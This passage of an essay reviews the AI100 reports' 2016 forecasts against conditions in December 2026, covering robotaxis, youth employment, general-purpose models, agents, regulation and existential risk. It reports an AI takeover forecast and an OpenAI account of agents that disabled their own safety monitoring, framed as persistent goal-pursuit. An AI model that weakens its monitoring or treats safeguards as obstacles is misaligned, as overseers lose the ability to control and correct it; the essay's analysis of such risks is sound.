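AI100's own leaders had seen them that way too. In 2018 Grosz and Stone wrote that general-purpose AI "remains science fiction", and the first report introduced its claim about superhuman robots with a remark about films and novels. The panel's sentence in effect corrects this view, though it doesn't say who held it.

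The tenth takeaway is also vague, because it doesn't say which risks have emerged. None of the twelve takeaways contains the words "existential", "extinction", "superintelligence" or "loss of control". A reader might think of systems that deceive their developers, systems that resist being switched off, or systems that help design their successors. These differ a good deal in how dangerous they are and how much evidence there is for each. "Emerging" also leaves the probability open, since it could describe a worrying laboratory result or an accident that has already hurt people.

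The sentence still matters because it appears in the third report's takeaways, which may be all that a busy official reads. That official will learn that some of the frightening stories have begun to come true, whereas someone who read only the first report's summary would have learned that there was no cause for concern.

| Subject | 2016 | 2021 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General AI | No sign of it; each application takes years of separate work | Still far off, but methods are becoming more general | General-purpose tools are in everyday use |
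| Gravest dangers | Public fear that holds back useful AI; lost jobs and unshared gains | Biased decisions, blind faith in technology, disinformation | Cyberattacks, military AI, faked recordings, concentration of power |
| Regulation | By sector; no law on "AI" in general | More oversight, with approval before sale for caregiving AI | Fragmented, with little agreement among states |
| Existential risk | No imminent threat; superhuman robots probably impossible | Not discussed; two sentences on loss of control | Not named in the takeaways; risks from "science fiction" are emerging |

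The 2026 entries, which come from the takeaways and Wooldridge's statement, mostly describe the world, while the 2016 entries include more advice. This is partly because the standing questions are about what has changed, and partly because there was so much to describe by 2026.

### A warning from Toronto in the same week

On the evening of Monday 9 November, the day before AI100 released the report, the safety researcher Paul Christiano gave the first of three lectures in Toronto organised by Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics. Christiano had co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the 2016 paper with the cleaning robot, with Dario Amodei and others, and had just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that Christiano opened with what he called his most important sentence, a warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover" by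 late 2029.

Christiano defined a takeover as AI systems pursuing their own goals and deciding what happens on Earth, much as people do now. Anyone trying to stop them would be as helpless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die during the takeover or soon after.

This is a far stronger claim than the safety researchers made in 2016. Stuart Russell agreed with the first panel that AI was no imminent threat, and their dispute was about the distant future. Christiano gave a period of three years, which ends just before 2030, the year the first panel chose for its study of city life. If he is right, the finding that Russell accepted in 2016 can no longer be defended on the ground that any threat is distant.

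Christiano's forecast is one researcher's judgement, and "high risk" doesn't specify a probability. Few people have studied the problem for as long, but that doesn't guarantee he has the timing right, and no takeover has happened from which to estimate the odds. Brooks would presumably answer that Christiano infers too much competence from impressive performance. But the third panel can't easily dismiss Christiano's forecast as too fast, because it told readers to expect five more years of surprises.

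The disagreement also exposes a problem with AI100's timetable. The third panel writes, "This report will be out of date by the time you read it," and the next one is not due until about 2031, after Christiano's three years will have passed. The Standing Committee can call a special study sooner if something is urgent.

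## The 2016 forecasts compared with December 2026

The first panel described life in 2030, which is about four years away, so some of its forecasts that look wrong now may still come true. But the panel also used undated phrases such as "soon" and "in the near term", which normally mean less than ten years.

### Self-driving cars

AI100 predicted in its chapter on transport that "autonomous transportation will soon be commonplace" and cited a business article that forecast 10 million self-driving cars on the road by 2020.

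Waymo, which grew out of the Google project that the panel described, leads the American market for driverless taxis. It had 4,488 vehicles in November 2026, according to recall filings summarised by the forecasting site FutureSearch, and served 15 cities. That month it reported providing over half a million trips a week. Cars that steer themselves but need an attentive driver, like the Teslas in the panel's chapter, are much more common.

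The most detailed figures come from California, where Waymo reports to a state regulator. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, counts 1,528,823 driverless rides there in September, 50% more than a year earlier. That is about 51,000 rides a day, or roughly one for every 760 of the state's approximately 39 million people. Driverless taxis are a common sight in San Francisco, but not yet in the typical North American city that the panel studied.

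The forecast could still come true by 2030. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) reports that the company also plans to have 8,000 by the end of 2026. If Waymo met that plan and then doubled its fleet every year, it would have 160,000 cars by the end of 2030, probably enough to make driverless taxis familiar in most large American cities. But in November it had little more than half of the 8,000 planned for the end of this year.

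The panel also expected city-dwellers to "own fewer cars, live further from work, and spend time differently". Robotaxis can't have had much effect on car ownership yet. Even if each of Waymo's vehicles had replaced ten private cars, that would be about 45,000 cars in a country with more than 280 million registered vehicles.

"Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030" makes its boldest transport forecast in the overview, which says traffic jams and parking problems would "become obsolete" as self-driving vehicles reshaped the city by 2030. The transport chapter is more careful, calling the effect on total driving hard to predict because shared rides could reduce it while empty cars and longer journeys could increase it.

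In the third quarter of 2026, Waymo's robotaxis drove 33.3 million miles in California to provide 4.08 million rides. That is about 8.2 miles of driving per ride, though the average ride was only 4.25 miles long. Hubbard reports that 47.9% of the miles had no rider, up from 41.1% in the previous quarter. At these averages, a person who takes a robotaxi instead of driving their own car nearly doubles the driving needed for the trip.

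This comparison is a little unfair because ordinary taxis also drive around empty, and Waymo's empty share may fall once demand catches up with its growing fleet. The forecast about parking is more plausible, since a robotaxi doesn't need a space near its passenger's destination. But if it keeps driving instead of parking, it adds to traffic.

The panel described Google's cars as needing no human input. Ten years later, Waymo's cars in California still stopped for help from remote staff about four times per 100 rides.

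The panel's forecast that accidents involving self-driving cars would attract more attention than those of human drivers, even if they were rarer, has held up very well. On 11 November 2026 California's motor vehicle department barred Waymo from freeways after its cars entered construction zones, because of "an imminent hazard to public safety", a phrase quoted in Popa's *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (2026). Waymo then suspended freeway rides in every city, according to Digital Journal's *Waymo pulls self-driving cars from US freeways after California ban* (2026).

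Yet Waymo's collision rate in California, counting even minor contact, had just fallen to 6.0 per million miles, the lowest in seven quarters. The ban could still be reasonable, because a car that is safe on average can be dangerous near road workers.

### Robots at home

The panel was much more cautious about home robots. It expected technical constraints and the cost of reliable machinery to limit them to "narrowly defined applications for the foreseeable future". This still looks right. Robot vacuum cleaners are common, but few homes have a robot that can cook, tidy up and do the laundry.

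The panel gave one optimistic date, suggesting that research on robot arms would become useful in the home "perhaps around 2025". In 2025, panel member Rodney Brooks was still arguing that robots would not learn dexterity from videos. The panel was right to doubt that people would commonly travel by flying quadcopter by 2030.

### Jobs

On employment, the panel expected AI to "replace tasks rather than jobs in the near term", with gradual change and few sharp transitions. This forecast has held for the economy as a whole. Some of the best data comes from *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), co-written by panel member Erik Brynjolfsson. The paper uses American payroll records up to June 2026 and finds no widespread job losses associated with AI.

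It has held less well for young people. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the others. Employment in the exposed occupations therefore fell by 19% relative to the others, compared with 15% a year earlier. Older workers show no comparable relative decline.

Employers created this gap mainly by hiring fewer young people, not by dismissing those they had. The panel's distinction between tasks and jobs doesn't capture this well. If software can do the tasks a firm usually gives to beginners, the firm needs fewer beginners, even if everyone who already works there keeps their job. For example, the panel reported that software had automated parts of first-year lawyers' work, but it didn't ask how many first-year lawyers firms would go on hiring.

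AI may not be the cause. Economists at Google blamed interest rates, according to Fortune (2026). Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap kept widening long after rates peaked, and that it remains when they leave out technology firms. But they call their results descriptive, not causal. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the trend began before generative AI was in wide use, and national surveys show smaller gaps than the payroll data.

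Other studies have had mixed results. SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, reports that other researchers have found similar effects on young people's hiring in the United States and Britain. In Canada, the national statistics agency found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, as Head Topics reported in November 2026 in *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*. Youth hiring there also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI. Brookings, a think tank in Washington, says research on the subject is still at an early stage.

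The panel's forecast about which work would remain for people was less accurate. The panel expected people to concentrate on what machines do less well, "including complex reasoning and creative expression". In November 2026 Claude and a mathematician proved the Riemann hypothesis, and AI100's third panel counts the creative industries among those AI is already transforming.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest a different division, between codified knowledge, which people can learn from textbooks and written procedures, and tacit knowledge, which they acquire through practice. Employment has fallen among young workers in occupations that rely on codified knowledge and risen among experienced workers in occupations that rely on tacit knowledge. A nurse who can tell from a patient's manner that something is wrong is using tacit knowledge. A mathematical proof may be far harder to produce than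 that judgement, but every step can be written down for a machine to learn from. The panel judged tasks partly by how hard they are for people, which turned out to be a poor guide to how hard they are for machines.

### Applications that need years of work

The panel's main technical claim was that each application of AI needs years of specialised research and careful construction. By 2026 this was plainly wrong for work with text and code, where general-purpose models now repair software and prove theorems.

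General-purpose models have also begun to do work previously done by specialised scientific systems. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* announced that the company's general-purpose models could design new proteins by reasoning and writing code. The proteins were meant to bind to a chosen target, which can be a first step towards a drug. In laboratory tests, the designs showed evidence of binding across five targets. About 11% of the designs worked, according to UA.News's summary of a report in Nature.

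Specialised models helped supply the protein sequences and choose between candidates, so years of tailored research contributed to the result. But GPT-6 could use those models as tools, so nobody had to spend years adapting it to design proteins.

The panel's claim still describes self-driving cars well. Google started its project in 2009, and in 2026 Waymo's engineers were still training its cars to handle roadworks.

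The panel also foresaw what people would do with chatbots. In the entertainment chapter, it expected conversation with machines to become "progressively more human-like" and new tools to help amateurs compose music. In the healthcare chapter, it hoped for assistants that could hold a free-form dialogue with doctors. It imagined these as separate products, each with its own developers, and did not foresee that a single system might do all three.

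### The limits of deep learning

The panel also expected researchers to run into the "inevitable limitations of purely end-to-end deep learning approaches" and return to some older methods. That return has partly happened. A neural network helped find the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but the proof was written and checked in Lean, which belongs to the tradition of logic and theorem proving that the panel said was losing attention in 2016.

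That combination resembles AlphaGo, the panel's example of several methods working together. The older methods returned because neural networks became good enough to use them as tools, whereas the panel had expected the older methods to return because deep learning had reached its limits. These successes don't show how far the networks would have got without such tools, so those limits may exist, but they didn't appear as early as the panel seems to have expected.

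### Agents and long-term goals

In 2016 the panel wrote that no machine had "self-sustaining long-term goals and intent", and that none was likely to in the near future. The closest thing to such a machine in 2026 is an AI agent, which is usually a language model running in a loop:

1. A person gives the agent a goal, such as finding and repairing a fault in a large program.
2. The model makes a plan and takes a step, perhaps by editing a file or running a test.
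3. It reads the result and chooses the next step. On a long task it also keeps notes, because it can only consider a limited amount of text at once.
4. It stops when it judges that the work is finished, when it reaches a limit on time or money, or when a person intervenes.

Agents now often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They couldn't do this while they made frequent mistakes. If a task has 100 steps and any uncorrected error ruins it, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish only about 37% of such tasks, while one that gets each step right 99.9% of the time will finish about 90%. A modest gain in reliability can therefore allow a system that could only answer questions to complete whole projects, especially if it can also notice and fix its own errors.

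Whether this refutes the panel depends on how strictly one reads its phrase. Agents have goals in a practical sense, since they choose steps that lead towards a result and try another way when one fails. A goal that takes a day is long-term compared with a chess program's next move, though short compared with a person's career. But few people would call the goals self-sustaining, because a person supplies the goal, a company pays for the computers, and the agent doesn't look for more to do when the run ends. A company could make a goal last for years by restarting an agent every day with the same instruction, such as keeping a website online, but the company would then be the one sustaining it.

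The panel's statement is probably still true if read strictly. But it is less reassuring than the panel intended, because an agent like Russell's coffee robot can cause trouble while pursuing a goal someone else gave it.

Some evidence now comes from real systems, including cases OpenAI has published in which its agents misbehaved. ABC News reported in October 2026 that OpenAI's agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring (*OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*). OpenAI said this might be harmless over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation.

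If persistence is the explanation, these agents behaved a little like the coffee robot, treating a safeguard as an obstacle to finishing the job. Russell's argument would then be more than a thought experiment. The agents' behavior doesn't show that agents want to survive or that they could defeat people determined to stop them, and OpenAI did discover what had happened. It also doesn't refute the panel's prediction about machines that choose to harm people, because an agent can switch off a safeguard without intending to hurt anyone.

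### The advice on regulation

The panel correctly predicted growing pressure for tougher regulation. It was also right that American law was unlikely to treat AI comprehensively in the near term. In December 2026 Congress still had not passed a general law on AI.

The report's advice is harder to judge than its forecasts. The panel said that attempts to regulate "AI" in general would be misguided, because AI has no clear definition and its risks differ between domains. The European Union passed a general law anyway, the AI Act, in 2024. The Act deals with the differences in risk by sorting systems mainly by use. It bans a few uses, places strict duties on others, such as software that selects job applicants, and leaves most alone. It also has separate rules for general-purpose models.

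Nobody can yet say how well the strict duties work, because the EU has postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026).

California and New York instead regulated the companies that develop the most capable models. California's law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), the act applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million and requires them to report serious incidents within 72 hours.

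These laws show that legislators can regulate AI without first settling what it is. California's law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetical operations, a count that developers can work out. But the panel's worry about definitions still applies in another form, because a dangerous model might one day fall below the threshold if AI100's third panel is right that progress will increasingly come from better algorithms and smaller models.

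The objection about differing risks is weaker for general-purpose models than it was for the systems of 2016. A hospital, a bank and a school may all use the same model. If it tends to work around safeguards, the fault will appear in all three places, and only the developer can correct it. A health regulator could protect the hospital but would have no authority over the model's training.

The two state laws also follow the panel's advice about how to regulate. The panel had concluded from the study of privacy law that broad duties, transparency and real enforcement work better than detailed instructions. California and New York let each company write its own safety framework and require the company to publish it. Enforcement is the weak part, since New York can fine a company at most $1 million for a first violation, which is no more than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company the law covers.

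Regulation by sector has had successes too. California's vehicle regulator identified a danger involving roadworks and banned one company's cars from driving on freeways. An agency responsible for all AI might well have missed the problem. The panel was right to want sector regulators and to want them to have more expertise, but it wrongly supposed that they would be enough, which was easier to believe when every system had a single use.

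### The pattern of the errors

The panel probably extended recent trends, which would explain why it generally expected too much of self-driving cars and too little of general-purpose software, yet was cautious about home robots and flying vehicles. Self-driving cars had improved surprisingly fast between 2004 and 2012, home robots had disappointed, and sixty years of research had not produced a general AI. After 2016, progress on cars slowed, home robots continued to disappoint, and general-purpose software improved far faster than before.

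Cars and chatbots diverged partly because people tolerate less error from cars. A car that handles 99.99% of miles safely will still get into trouble once every 10,000 miles on average, which is more than once a year for many drivers. Nobody should sell such a car for use without a human at the wheel. A chatbot that gives a good answer nine times out of ten is useful to someone who can check its answers. Its developer can release it early and improve it later, while a robotaxi company must first deal with thousands of rare situations. Chatbots are also easier to scale, since each additional robotaxi requires another car. Although the panel had warned that the difficulty of making reliable hardware was "not to be underestimated", it underestimated that difficulty in its forecast for cars.

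The results differ greatly in how much they matter for existential risk.

| Forecast | Position in December 2026 | Bearing on existential risk |
|---|---|---|
| Self-driving cars soon commonplace | Late, but still possible by 2030 | Almost none |
| Traffic jams obsolete | No sign of it; many empty miles | None |
| Home robots remain narrow | Correct so far | Some: machines still need people for physical work |
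| AI replaces tasks before jobs | Correct overall, in doubt for young workers | Little |
| People keep complex reasoning | Failing in mathematics and software | Large: AI research consists of such work |
| Each application needs years of work | Wrong for text and code, true for driving | Large: it was the main reason to think general AI remote |
| No self-sustaining long-term goals | True if read strictly | Large, but borrowed goals can also be dangerous |
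| Regulating AI in general is misguided | Too early to judge | Some: the new laws cover the most capable models |

The slow arrival of robotaxis shows that impressive prototypes can take decades to become ordinary products, and people sometimes cite it as a reason to doubt all grand claims about AI. But I. J. Good's intelligence explosion would depend on machines that can do AI research. That work consists largely of mathematics, programming and experiments on computers, which are the areas where machines have improved most.

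The slow progress of robots is also slightly reassuring, because an AI system that tried to do without people would still need them to repair power stations and make computer chips, which robots cannot yet take over. It could still do great damage through computer networks, or persuade or pay people to act for it.

The results remove the panel's main reason for treating general AI as remote. They also make it more urgent to find out whether very capable systems are difficult to control, though none of them shows that such a system would escape human control. The finding that AI was not an imminent threat to humankind was reasonable in 2016 and proved correct over the following ten years. Those years don't show that it will hold for the next ten, because the panel based its finding on specialised machines, and the most capable systems are no longer specialised.
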